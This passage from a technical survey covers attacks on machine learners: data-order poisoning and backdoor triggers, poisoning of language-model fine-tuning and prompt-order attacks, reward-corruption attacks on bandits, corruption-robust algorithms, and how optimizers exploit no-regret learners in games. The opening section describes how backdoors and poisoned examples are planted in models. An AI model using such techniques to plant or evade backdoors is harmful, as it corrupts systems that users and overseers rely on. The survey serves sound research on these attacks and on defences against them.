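They also planted backdoors, which make a model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. The attacker searched for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with the trigger. When the attacker had access to the model, a flag-like trigger worked on 91% of test images, compared with over 99% when the attacker altered the training data and about 10% by chance. Without access, it worked on 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size. The results varied widely between target classes, and a trigger of nine white lines worked on only 34% of images even with access. This attack repeats some examples and leaves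 out others, so an audit that counted examples could detect it.

Later attacks that only change the order have had mixed results. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose which 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits a small network saw first, aiming to make parts of the network permanently inactive. Accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.93% to 95.04%, but they ran each condition only once, so some of that difference may be chance. They had to add 200 synthetic examples to lower accuracy to 86–88%. Language models are also sensitive to the order of the worked examples in a prompt. *PEARL* (2025) tried every order and, by its own threshold for a successful attack, found a damaging one for more than 50% of test items on one dataset and more than 80% on another.

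Shuffling doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the content of some examples. In fine-tuning experiments on a language model, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that harmful examples worked best when spread evenly through training. When they all came at the start, later training on clean data removed most of their effect.

To guard against reordering, Shumailov and colleagues want developers to be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the trainer derives the data order from a seed tied to the dataset, so a verifier can recompute it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) selects batches with verifiable random functions, which produce random numbers and a proof that nobody chose them. Both schemes mainly target dishonest trainers, though an intruder's reordering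 should fail the same check. Neither the seed nor the proof helps if the dataset contains near-copies with almost the same gradients, and *zkUnlearner* adds a separate test to flag those.

### Changing the rewards a learner sees

So far the learner's record of its payoffs has been accurate. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, distinguish an optimizer that acts only through a game's payoffs from an attacker that controls the learner's feedback. A website's rival could alter the feedback with fake clicks, and an intruder could tamper with the part of a large system that matches its choices with their results.

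In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) place an attacker between a bandit learner and its environment. After each choice, the attacker sees the action and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner records it. The attacker wants the learner to choose a target action nearly all the time, while keeping the total size of the changes small.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.6 and B, the attacker's target, always gives 0.5. The learner uses a version of the ε-greedy rule. It tries each action once and then picks the one with the higher average reward, except that in round t it explores with probability 2/t by picking an action at random. The attacker subtracts 0.2 from the reward every time the learner picks A. A now appears to give 0.4, so after the first try the learner picks it only when exploring, for a total of about 9 times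 in 10,000 rounds. The attacker has changed the rewards by less than 2 in total, and the learner has lost about 1,000 compared with always picking A. Over a million rounds, the total change rises to only 2.8 and the learner's loss to about 100,000.

The regret guarantee still holds, because A was worse according to the rewards the learner recorded. Any learner with low regret must mostly stop choosing an action that looks worse, and once it does, the attacker rarely has to alter a reward. If the attacker raised B's reward instead, it would have to add at least 0.1 in nearly every round, because the learner keeps choosing B. The attacker's total change to the rewards stays small only with bandit feedback. If the learner saw both payoffs after every round, the attacker would have to lower A's recorded payoff by at least 0.1 per round on average, or 1,000 over the 10,000 rounds.

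Real rewards vary, and the attacker may not know their averages. In the attack by Jun and colleagues, the attacker estimates these averages as it goes and pushes every other action's recorded average below the target's by a safe margin. They analyse this attack on UCB, which plays the action with the highest average plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Suppose there are two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker uses an extra margin of 0.1. By their theorem, with 95% probability, the learner chooses the target in at least 9,915 of 10,000 rounds and the attacker's changes total no more than about 36.

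*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack that doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm. The attack forces regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, on any bandit algorithm that would otherwise have sublinear regret, while the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically in T. The paper also considers a news site that updates its algorithm every night from the day's clicks. An attacker who can edit the clicks before the update can compute the smallest changes that make the algorithm favour a chosen article. Algorithms designed for hostile payoffs are also vulnerable, and *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) studies attacks on them.

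These attacks make a target's competitors look worse, whereas fake reviews usually praise the product itself. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can only add plausible records to the data an algorithm starts with. If the target's true reward is close to the lowest possible value, the attacker has little room to make the other actions look worse than the target. They prove that any attack on UCB whose total effort grows as slowly as possible must then devote a lasting share of that effort to promoting the target.

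Attacks with low total cost are sometimes impossible. In models where actions share parameters, lowering the apparent reward of one action can also lower that of the target action. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a test for whether low-cost attacks are possible in reinforcement learning problems with linear structure. If a problem fails the test, no attack with a sublinear total cost can make the learner follow the target policy in almost every episode.

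### Algorithms that tolerate corrupted rewards

Liu and Shroff point out that their negative result depends on the attacker seeing the learner's choice first. Other work requires the attacker to commit to its changes for all actions before the learner chooses. Against a learner that randomizes, the attacker in the example would then have to alter A's reward even in rounds where the learner plays B. UCB doesn't randomize, so an attacker that knows the history can still predict its choice. According to *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026), an adversary can force UCB-type methods into regret proportional to T once the total corruption exceeds the order of log T. The paper also bounds the regret of a regularized version of EXP3 under corruption.

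*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes the two early guarantees. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Lykouris and colleagues obtained regret of order K·C·Σ 1/Δ_a in 2018, and Gupta and colleagues reduced it to K·C + Σ 1/Δ_a in 2019, where C is the total corruption, K is the number of actions and Δ_a is the gap between the best average reward and action a's. With ten actions, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, and C = 100, the earlier bound is 90,000 and the later one is 1,090. The earlier bound is uninformative over 100,000 rounds, because even the worst learner would lose only 10,000.

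Additive bounds like Gupta's are now the standard goal. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) reports that the best known guarantee is of order d√T + dC when rewards depend linearly on d features. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 500, the two terms are 10,000 and 5,000. The paper keeps the same model of corruption but allows noise with occasional extreme values. Regret bounds can be larger for more general reward models. The bound in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) multiplies T by the number of corrupted rounds inside a square root, so quadrupling a large number of corrupted rounds doubles the bound.

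Many of these algorithms need to know C, or at least an upper limit on it. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that an overestimate is safe but weakens the regret bound. It also cites a theorem by He and colleagues (2022) for linear bandits, which applies when the learner knows no such limit and the attacker sees its choices. If the learner has regret R_T on clean data, corruption of order R_T/d can drive its regret to grow in proportion to T, so a learner that does better on clean data can be defeated with less corruption. For ten features and a million rounds, the corruption needed is about 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per round.

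Not knowing C can weaken the regret guarantee a learner can achieve, even when the attacker fixes its changes in advance. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets prices using information about each buyer. It proves that no algorithm that lacks C, even a randomized one, can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T. Corruption can also make a problem hard when it is easy on clean data. For linear bandits, *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs cases in which the regret due to corruption can grow without limit while the constant that governs regret on clean data stays bounded.

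Instead of being designed for a known C, a learner can be trained against simulated attackers, though this approach lacks a comparable worst-case proof. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trained a model this way to solve bandit problems from the history in its context. It compared the model with Thompson Sampling, which picks actions by drawing from its current beliefs about their rewards. Against an attacker trained on Thompson Sampling, the model's total regret was about 14, compared with 28 for Thompson Sampling. When the rewards were not corrupted, Thompson Sampling did better, with a regret of 8.9 compared with the model's 12.4.

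## What an opponent can gain in general-sum games

An optimizer that cannot predict the learner's random draws or tamper with its feedback can still gain through its own choice of moves. If it plays a fixed mixed strategy, it earns close to the Stackelberg value per round against almost any no-regret learner. In some games it can earn much more by changing its play over time, while the learner's external regret stays near zero.

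### The Stackelberg guarantee

Let α be the mixed strategy that achieves the Stackelberg value V, and let b be the learner's best response to α. The proof must handle ties between b and other actions, such as the tie between Left and Right in Conitzer's game.

Deng and colleagues break such ties with their assumption that the learner has no weakly dominated action. Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, then gives a strategy α′ against which b beats each of the learner's other actions by at least κ > 0. The optimizer plays α with probability 1 − δ and α′ with probability δ. This makes b the only best response, and each round the learner plays another action adds at least δκ to its regret.

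If the learner's regret is at most R_T, it therefore plays other actions in at most R_T/(δκ) rounds. With payoffs between −1 and 1, each of those rounds costs the optimizer at most 2, so its expected total is at least

VT − δ(V − u_O(α′, b))T − 2R_T/(δκ).

A smaller δ reduces the first loss and increases the second. If R_T grows as the square root of T, setting δ proportional to T^(−1/4) keeps both losses on the order of T^(3/4), so the loss per round tends to zero.

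In Conitzer's game, V is 2.5, and α′ can be Down, against which Right earns the learner 1 more than Left. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 167 and the best δ is about 0.26, so the optimizer plays Up with probability 0.37. This guarantees the optimizer an average of at least 2.24 per round. Over a million rounds, the guarantee rises to 2.42.

The assumption about dominated actions is needed because if two of the learner's actions always gave it the same payoff, it would have no reason to choose the one the optimizer prefers. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, use a slightly weaker condition, under which each action is either the only best response to some strategy or never a best response. They also point out that an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs can compute its Stackelberg strategy quickly by solving a few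 small linear programs.

### Two cases with no further gain

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell add up to the same number, so any gain for the learner is an equal loss for the optimizer. The optimizer's moves over the whole game average out to a single mixed strategy. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as it would have by playing a best response to that strategy in every round. The optimizer therefore earns at most what the average strategy would earn against a best response, plus the learner's regret. Per round, the first part is at most V, and the regret approaches zero as the game gets longer.

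Deng and colleagues prove that the same limit holds in any game where the learner has only two actions. Suppose these are Left and Right, and consider the rounds in which the learner played Left. If Right would have earned the learner noticeably more in those rounds, always playing Right would have beaten its actual play by the same amount, because it already played Right in all the others. Low external regret rules this out. Left is therefore close to a best response to the optimizer's average strategy over the Left rounds, so the optimizer can't earn much more than V per round in them. The same argument applies to the Right rounds. In Conitzer's game, then, the optimizer can earn no more than about 2.5 per round in the long run against a no-regret learner, whatever its plan.

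With three actions, the argument fails. Always playing Mid, for example, would change the learner's choice in both the Left rounds and the Right rounds. Mid could be much better than Right in the Right rounds and much worse than Left in the Left rounds, so that the learner has no regret relative to Mid over the whole game.

### A game in which changing play pays

Deng and colleagues construct a game in which this happens. The version below sets a small parameter in their payoff table to 0.1. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

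| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer plays Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2. If it plays Down half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. It can get 0 by always playing Up, because the learner then prefers Left.

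Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, and that the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. After the first half, the totals for Left, Mid and Right are 50, −500 and 0. Each round of Down then lowers Left's total by 1 and raises Mid's by 1. Left falls behind Right after 50 of these rounds, but Mid doesn't catch up with Right until the end.

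| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns | Mid would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | −500 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 | 450 |
| Total | | | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The optimizer earns about 900, or 0.9 per round more than any fixed strategy could earn in the long run. (The exact figure depends on how the learner breaks ties.)

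The learner ends with a total of 0. Always playing Left would have earned −450, and always playing Mid or Right would have earned 0, so the learner has no external regret. Yet in each of the last 450 rounds it played Right and earned 0 when Mid would have earned 1, so it gave up 450 against the optimizer's actual moves. External regret does not capture this loss because Mid's losses in the first half cancel its gains in the second. The learner would also have done better against an optimizer that always played Up, earning 100.

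The gain depends on the order of the optimizer's moves. If the optimizer plays the 500 Downs first, Mid takes the lead immediately and keeps it, and the optimizer loses about 2,000. If it alternates Up and Down, it roughly breaks even. If it chooses between them with a fair coin each round, the learner plays Mid about half the time and the optimizer loses about 1 per round on average.

In a short game, the optimizer gains less against a less decisive learner. Against Hedge with the learning rate from Hartline's formula, scaled to payoffs between −1 and 1, the optimizer loses about 426 in the first half because Hedge often plays Mid or Right before it settles on Left. The optimizer gains about 687 in the second half, so it ends about 261 ahead. If it played Up throughout, it would lose about 656 because Hedge learns Left so slowly. Over 100,000 rounds, with the learning rate adjusted to match,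 the half-and-half plan earns about 0.80 per round.

Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works against every mean-based learner if the game is long enough. Such learners, including Hedge, are therefore manipulable, meaning that in some game an optimizer can earn a lasting gain over its best fixed strategy by changing its play over time. A learner with low swap regret is not manipulable, because swap regret would include the 450 the learner lost by playing Right instead of Mid.

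### Steering the learner as a control problem

A mean-based learner's next choice depends almost entirely on its actions' cumulative payoffs. Deng and colleagues treat these totals as the state of a system that the optimizer steers. With N learner actions, the state is a point with N coordinates that starts at zero, and each optimizer move shifts it in a known direction. The space divides into N regions according to which action has the highest total, and the learner's response depends on which region contains the point.

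A plan is a list of mixed strategies and the fraction of the game for which the optimizer plays each one. Its value is the optimizer's average payoff along the resulting path of play. Let U* be the highest value a plan can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer that fixes its plan in advance can earn as close as it likes to U* per round against every mean-based learner. No plan fixed in advance can guarantee more than U* against all of them, though the optimizer may earn more against a particular learner.

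They also simplify the search. Only differences between the totals matter, so N − 1 coordinates are enough. Merging consecutive steps within one region into a single mixed step leaves the average payoff unchanged, so an optimal path needs to turn only at the boundaries between regions. Doubling the length of every step doubles the total payoff but not the average.

In the three-action game, we can use these ideas to find the best plan by hand. While Right leads, each Down earns the optimizer 2 and reduces Mid's deficit relative to Right by 1, while each Up loses it 2 and increases the deficit by 1. To profit, the optimizer therefore has to increase Mid's deficit while Left leads, when playing Up loses it nothing. Ten Ups put Mid 10 behind Right and Left 1 ahead of Right. One Down then removes Left's lead and leaves Mid 9 behind. After these 11 rounds, the optimizer can play Down for 9 more,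 earning 18 over 20 rounds, or 0.9 per round. The half-and-half plan is therefore the best one against a learner that always plays the leading action.

The optimizer does worse if it merges these steps. Mixing ten parts Up with one part Down for the first 550 rounds would move the state to the same point, but Left and Right would stay roughly tied throughout, and the optimizer would lose utility whenever the learner chose Right. Playing the Ups first avoids this by building a lead for Left.

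Deng and colleagues had no method, even a slow one, for finding the best path in general games. They conjectured that the best path either takes at most N steps from the starting point, each in a different region, or repeats a circuit of at most N steps that returns the totals to the same proportions, at the same or a larger scale.

### How much low regret alone permits

The control problem gives the limit on an optimizer's gains against mean-based learners, but other no-regret learners may allow larger gains. Brown and colleagues calculate the highest payoff an optimizer could get against any no-regret learner. They consider every long-run frequency of action pairs that would leave the learner without regret, and use a linear program to find the one with the highest payoff for the optimizer.

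For the three-action game, this limit is 22/21, or about 1.05 per round. To reach it, the optimizer plays Up in 10 of every 21 rounds, and the learner plays Left in those rounds. In the other 11, the optimizer plays Down and the learner plays Right. The learner averages 1/21 per round, the same as it would get by always playing Mid.

Brown and colleagues prove that at least one no-regret algorithm lets the optimizer gain the full amount. The algorithm follows a schedule agreed with the optimizer and reverts to ordinary no-regret learning if the optimizer departs too often. Nobody would choose this algorithm for its own sake, but it shows that one can infer little about the optimizer's earnings from a regret guarantee.

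They also describe a game in which the limit exceeds the Stackelberg value, but no optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. An optimizer could reach the limit only if the learner played dominated actions, which a mean-based learner almost never does. Whether a learner loses anything to a planning opponent therefore depends on the game as well as the learner's update rule.

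### The difficulty of finding the best plan

Researchers have since shown that no fast algorithm can find a near-optimal plan in every game unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have no fast algorithm even though a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, proved the first such result for fictitious play, another name for follow-the-leader. They start from the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, and construct games in which it is hard to tell whether the optimizer's best possible total is T or at most T − 1. They note that the result rules out only plans that come within less than 1 of the best total over the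 whole game, and that fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both limitations by proving hardness for Hedge. In their games, any fast algorithm sometimes falls short of the best total by at least cT, for some constant c > 0, an average loss of at least c per round. The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. The result holds even when Hedge changes very slowly, with a learning rate as low as T^(−0.99), and when the number of actions is only a small power of T.

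*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to every sufficiently sharp mean-based learner whose probabilities are a known function of past payoffs. A learner is sharp enough if it almost stops playing an action once that action's total payoff falls behind by a gap that grows more slowly than T^(1−ζ), where ζ is a positive constant below 1/2. Hedge with the usual learning rate qualifies because a gap of order √T·log T is enough. The result also covers several other standard rules if their learning rates are high enough.

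Their games use the same kind of preparation and harvest as the three-action game. The source problem is to find a large independent set in a network, which is a set of points with no links between them. For each point v in a network of N points, the learner has an action that pays the optimizer 1 per round when the optimizer plays the matching "harvest" move. The optimizer first spends Nk rounds on a setup move that lowers the total of every such action to −k. It then plays v's "activate" move for 3k/2 rounds, which raises v's total to k/2, and harvests for k/2 rounds until the total returns to 0.

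The learner also has an alarm action for each link. Its total starts at −3k/2 after the setup and rises by 3k/2 each time the optimizer activates an end of the link. If the optimizer has activated only one end, the alarm's total is 0 and v's action has the highest total during the harvest. If it has activated both, the alarm's total is 3k/2, which is above k/2, so the learner plays the alarm and the optimizer earns nothing. A profitable plan must therefore avoid activating linked points, and a nearly optimal plan would reveal a large independent set.

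Mixed strategies don't make the optimizer's problem easy here, though they do make the best commitment easy to compute in one-shot games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis let the optimizer play any mixed strategy in each round but compare it only with the best sequence of unmixed moves. Their proof can recover an independent set from the total weight on each move, even if the optimizer spreads that weight over many moves at once.

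### Why hardness does not protect a learner

These theorems concern plans that come close to the optimum in every game, but an opponent needs only a plan that is profitable in the game it is playing. The half-and-half plan in the three-action game requires no search, and an optimizer can always use its Stackelberg strategy, which is easy to compute.

A hard optimization problem may also allow good approximations. The travelling salesman result behind the 2025 theorem shows that it is hard to find routes within about 0.2% of the shortest. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that approximation is hard even with a much larger shortfall, equal to a quarter of what their harvesting plan earns when the network has the largest independent set they consider. But they construct their games to prove this, and the games grow with the number of rounds. With N = 100, the optimizer has 201 moves and the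 game lasts more than 600 million rounds.

The optimizer's best plan is much easier to compute in small games. If the learner runs Hedge with full information, its state in the three-action game depends only on how many Ups and Downs the optimizer has played. Over 1,000 rounds there are 500,500 such states, and a computer can work backwards from the last round to find the best sequence of unmixed moves exactly. This method becomes impractical when the optimizer has many moves to choose from. With ten, there are about 3 × 10^21 possible states before the last round alone, though the optimizer could still search for a good plan without examining them all.

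Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman list several cases with efficient solutions. Guo and Mu (2023) found a fast method for playing against Hedge when each player has two actions, and Masoumian and Wright (2024) found one for opponents with a small, bounded memory. Researchers have also found efficient plans for particular auctions and contracts, whose structure simplifies the search.

Small random changes to the payoffs might also remove the difficulty. The alarms in Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's games depend on exact payoffs, and the paper leaves open how much random noise the hardness result can withstand. Real payoffs are rarely that exact. A designer should therefore treat a mean-based learner as exploitable unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, such as the learner having only two actions.

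### What the optimizer has to know

All three hardness results assume that the optimizer knows both players' payoffs and the learner's update rule. The three-action plan requires less knowledge, because it works against any mean-based learner, whatever its exact update rule, and the optimizer doesn't have to watch the learner's choices.

The optimizer needs to know roughly when the game will end. If play stopped after round 550, it would have earned nothing. If play continued past round 1,000 and the optimizer kept playing Down, Mid would take the lead and the optimizer would lose 2 in each further round.

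The plan also depends on the learner's payoffs. If the learner's payoff for Mid against Down were 1.25 instead of 1, Mid would overtake Right after 400 plays of Down, and an optimizer that kept to the original plan would earn about 500 instead of 900. An optimizer that watched the learner's choices would see it switch to Mid and could change its plan.

Such switches reveal the learner's payoffs. In the original game, the learner switches from Left to Right after 500 Ups and 50 Downs. The total payoffs of Left and Right must be about equal at that point, so Left's advantage over Right against Up is about a tenth of its disadvantage against Down. From that ratio, the optimizer can work out how often it can play Down before Left stops being better than Right.

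Brown and colleagues study how an optimizer that knows only its own payoffs can find its Stackelberg strategy. Earlier methods assume that the optimizer can commit to any mixed strategy and immediately see the best response. Against a learner, the optimizer has to test each strategy by playing it until the learner's record reflects it. With a generic no-regret learner, this can require enough rounds to outweigh all earlier play. If the first test takes 100 rounds and each later test lasts as long as all the earlier ones combined, 20 tests take over 52 million rounds.

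Some learners have low regret over every stretch of the game as well as over the whole. For example, online gradient descent adjusts its strategy a little after each round in the direction that would have increased its payoff. These learners respond to recent play, so each test can be short. If 1,000 rounds were enough for each test, 20 tests would take 20,000. Brown and colleagues prove that the total number of rounds against these learners grows only polynomially with the number of tests. Both results require that any learner action that is ever a best response be a best response to a reasonably large share of the optimizer's strategies. Otherwise, the tests could easily miss it.

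Brown and colleagues construct games with M optimizer moves in which learning the Stackelberg strategy takes a number of rounds exponential in M against one mean-based learner, but only polynomial in M against any learner with low swap regret. The learner in these games has "safety" actions that do fairly well against several optimizer moves. The mean-based learner keeps playing one of these actions until a single optimizer move dominates its entire history, so each test has to lengthen that history by a constant factor. The long memory that makes mean-based learners manipulable therefore also makes their payoffs slower to discover.

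An optimizer may settle for less than the best commitment and look instead for a strategy that no small change would improve. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe a 2025 method by Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang that does this by shifting the learner's history gradually and exploring neighbouring best responses, so the optimizer doesn't have to outweigh the whole history for each test. Under assumptions about the game's geometry, the time it needs is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the accuracy required. They also report that *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* describes how an optimizer can infer the learner's payoffs from its behaviour, under further assumptions about how the learner updates, and use them to steer play.

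## What an opponent can gain in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game played for T rounds against a no-regret learner, an optimizer can't beat its best fixed strategy by an amount proportional to T. It can still earn a surplus, meaning a total payoff above T times the game value.

### The bounds on the total

Let V be the value of the game to the optimizer, and let G be the optimizer's expected total payoff over T rounds. A max-min strategy earns at least V per round in expectation whatever the learner does, so an optimizer that plays one every round gets G ≥ VT.

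The upper bound follows from the earlier argument about constant-sum games. Let x̄ be the optimizer's average mixed strategy over the game, and let w(x̄) be what x̄ earns per round against the learner's best response to it. The learner's regret R_T is then G − w(x̄)T, which gives

G − VT = R_T − (V − w(x̄))T.

No strategy can guarantee more than V, so w(x̄) ≤ V and the surplus is at most R_T. The most the optimizer can earn is therefore between VT and VT plus the learner's regret bound. If that bound grows more slowly than T, the surplus per round tends to zero, but the total surplus may keep growing. For Hedge in matching pennies, the limit rises from the earlier figure of about 333 over 10,000 rounds to about 3,330 over a million.

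Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use this equation to weigh what the optimizer gains from the learner's regret against what it loses when its average play departs from a max-min strategy. Over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, an optimizer that showed heads 60% of the time would lose 2,000 from this departure, far more than the 333 it could gain from the learner's regret. To make a net gain, it must show heads between about 48.3% and 51.7% of the time overall, but it can choose the order.

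### Follow-the-regularized-leader

Hedge belongs to a family of rules called follow-the-regularized-leader, or FTRL. Each round, an FTRL learner plays the mixed strategy y that maximizes

η Σ_a y(a)S(a) − h(y),

where S(a) is the total payoff of action a so far and η is the step size. The function h, called the regularizer, penalizes putting most of the probability on a few actions. With h(y) = Σ y(a) ln y(a), the rule is Hedge with weights e^(ηS(a)). With half the sum of the squared probabilities, it is a Euclidean rule closely related to online gradient descent. If one of two actions leads by d, Hedge plays it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), which never reaches 1. The Euclidean rule plays it with probability 1/2 + ηd/2 and drops the other action once this reaches 1.

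The standard regret bound for FTRL has the form A/η + BηT, where A and B depend on the regularizer and the payoffs. The first term reflects how slowly the learner moves away from its initial mix, and the second reflects the one-round delay in its reaction to each move. For Hedge with m actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, results by Assos and colleagues limit the surplus to (ln m)/η + ηT/2. The table gives the values for T = 10,000.

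| Step size η | 1/η | ηT | Hedge's limit with three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 511 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,104 |

The limit for three actions is lowest, at 148, when the step size η is about 0.015. If η is chosen this way for each game length T, the limit grows as √T. A learner that uses the same η for every T isn't no-regret, because the second term of the limit then grows in proportion to T.

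### Profiting while the learner tries inferior actions

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) identifies two ways for an optimizer to gain from a learner. Passive extraction uses a fixed strategy and gains on the order of 1/η, while active extraction varies the strategy and gains on the order of ηT.

As an example of the passive kind, suppose the learner in matching pennies can also pass, which always loses it 0.5. The game value is still 0, because the learner never has to pass. If the optimizer tosses a fair coin every round, heads and tails both give the learner 0 on average, so passing is its only inferior action. Hedge starts by passing with probability 1/3 and does so less often as the losses add up. Over 10,000 rounds, the optimizer earns about 4 if η is 0.1, 41 if it is 0.01 and 402 if it is 0.001.

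Doubling the learner's loss from passing would hardly change these totals, since Hedge would stop passing about twice as fast. According to Assos and colleagues, the surplus from a fixed max-min strategy approaches ln(m/k)/η as ηT grows, where m is the number of actions the learner has and k is the number of those that are best responses to the strategy. In the example, this is ln(3/2)/η.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to other regularizers that sum a separate term for each action's probability. They show that the passive surplus is of order N/η for a given game and regularizer, where N is the number of inferior actions. The exact formula for Hedge shows that the surplus grows more slowly with N than this suggests. With a single best response, going from 10 actions to 100 only doubles the limit, from 2.3/η to 4.6/η.

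If N is zero, a fixed max-min strategy earns no surplus. This happens in ordinary matching pennies, where heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin, and in rock-paper-scissors, where all three actions do equally well against uniform play.

### Profiting from delayed adjustment

The optimizer can still profit in these games by alternating between actions. In matching pennies, betting against the side Hedge is more likely to play produces this alternation. With η = 0.1, the optimizer breaks even when it shows heads, then earns about 0.10 on average by showing tails while Hedge is more likely to play heads.

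Assos and colleagues calculate that for each pair of rounds, the optimizer gains tanh(η), which is close to η for small step sizes. Over 10,000 rounds, it gains 498, 50 or 5 at the three step sizes in the table, almost exactly ηT/2. It doesn't need to know the step size, but it does take a risk, since an opponent that noticed the pattern would win every round.

In other games, the optimizer can alternate between two mixed strategies that average to its max-min strategy. This works if two of the learner's best responses to the max-min strategy give different payoffs against some move the optimizer uses. The learner then has a different better response to each of the two strategies, and it is always adjusting to the previous strategy. If the learner has only one best response to the max-min strategy, it eventually settles on that action, and alternating gains the optimizer little.

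Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that games with random payoffs usually meet this condition. A 30 × 30 game with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 meets it with probability at least 99.8%. Alternating then earns a surplus proportional to ηT if the step size is small enough. The guaranteed constant of proportionality for this game is below 10^(−18), so the theorem shows how the surplus scales but gives almost no information about its size.

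### Why order does not matter in continuous time

If the learner adjusted continuously, alternating between heads and tails would earn the optimizer nothing in matching pennies. With η = 0.1, the learner would drift towards heads while the optimizer showed heads, and the optimizer would lose about 0.05 over that round. The learner would drift back while the optimizer showed tails, and the optimizer would regain the 0.05. In the discrete game, the learner can't adjust during a round, so the optimizer loses nothing on heads and gains the full 0.10 on tails.

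The general argument for Hedge uses the function

Φ(S) = (1/η) ln Σ_a e^(ηS(a)).

As the totals change, Φ changes at the rate Σ_a y(a)·dS(a)/dt, which is the rate at which the learner earns. In a zero-sum game, the optimizer earns at the negative of this rate, so its total is Φ at the start minus Φ at the end. The final totals depend only on how much time the optimizer spent on each move. Any two plans with the same average strategy therefore earn the same amount, and some constant strategy does as well as any plan.

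Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this argument from Hedge to FTRL in general. They also show that in discrete time, the optimizer earns the continuous-time amount plus a non-negative bonus in every round. For Hedge with payoffs between −1 and 1, the bonus is at most η/2 per round. The order of the optimizer's moves affects its total payoff only through these bonuses.

Finding the best constant strategy is a convex minimization problem, which is far easier than planning in general-sum games. But the running time depends on the length of the game, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that Assos and colleagues left this factor out of their estimate.

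### The choice of regularizer

In the passing example with η = 0.01, the Euclidean rule stops passing after 100 rounds and loses about 8 to an opponent who flips a fair coin, compared with Hedge's 41. But it adjusts more sharply to each round, so an opponent who alternates in ordinary matching pennies earns 100 against it over 10,000 rounds, compared with 50 against Hedge. Halving the Euclidean rule's step size reduces its loss to the alternating opponent to 50, the same as Hedge's, and raises its loss to the coin-flipping opponent to about 17, which is still less than Hedge's, so the Euclidean rule is the better choice here.

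With many actions, Hedge can instead have the smaller regret bound, because the second term of the Euclidean bound grows with the number of actions. For 30 actions and 10,000 rounds, the best bound is about 540 for the Euclidean rule and 260 for Hedge.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also consider how much a learner must give up before it comes within a distance ε of its best response. They find that as ε shrinks, this amount stays bounded for the Euclidean rule but grows as ln(1/ε) for Hedge, which never reduces an action's probability to zero.

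### Experiments

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis tested fixed and alternating play in rock-paper-scissors, in a 3 × 4 game where two of the learner's actions are inferior, and in one random 30 × 30 game. The learner had full information and used Hedge, the Euclidean rule or Tsallis entropy regularization. Step sizes ranged from 1 down to 1/T.

In 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, fixed play earned exactly nothing, while alternating play earned a surplus against all three learners. In the other two games, fixed play also earned a surplus, which was larger for smaller step sizes. Alternating increased that surplus, and did so most when the step size was large. In the 10,000-round random game, the Euclidean learner lost the least to fixed play and, at the largest step size, by far the most to alternating play. These results match the theory, but one random game isn't enough to estimate the typical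 surplus.

The results were less clear with bandit feedback, where the learner estimates its payoffs from the actions it takes. Over 500 runs of 5,000 rounds each, the median surplus still showed the passive gain in the two games with inferior actions. Alternating had no clear additional effect, and the median stayed near zero in rock-paper-scissors.

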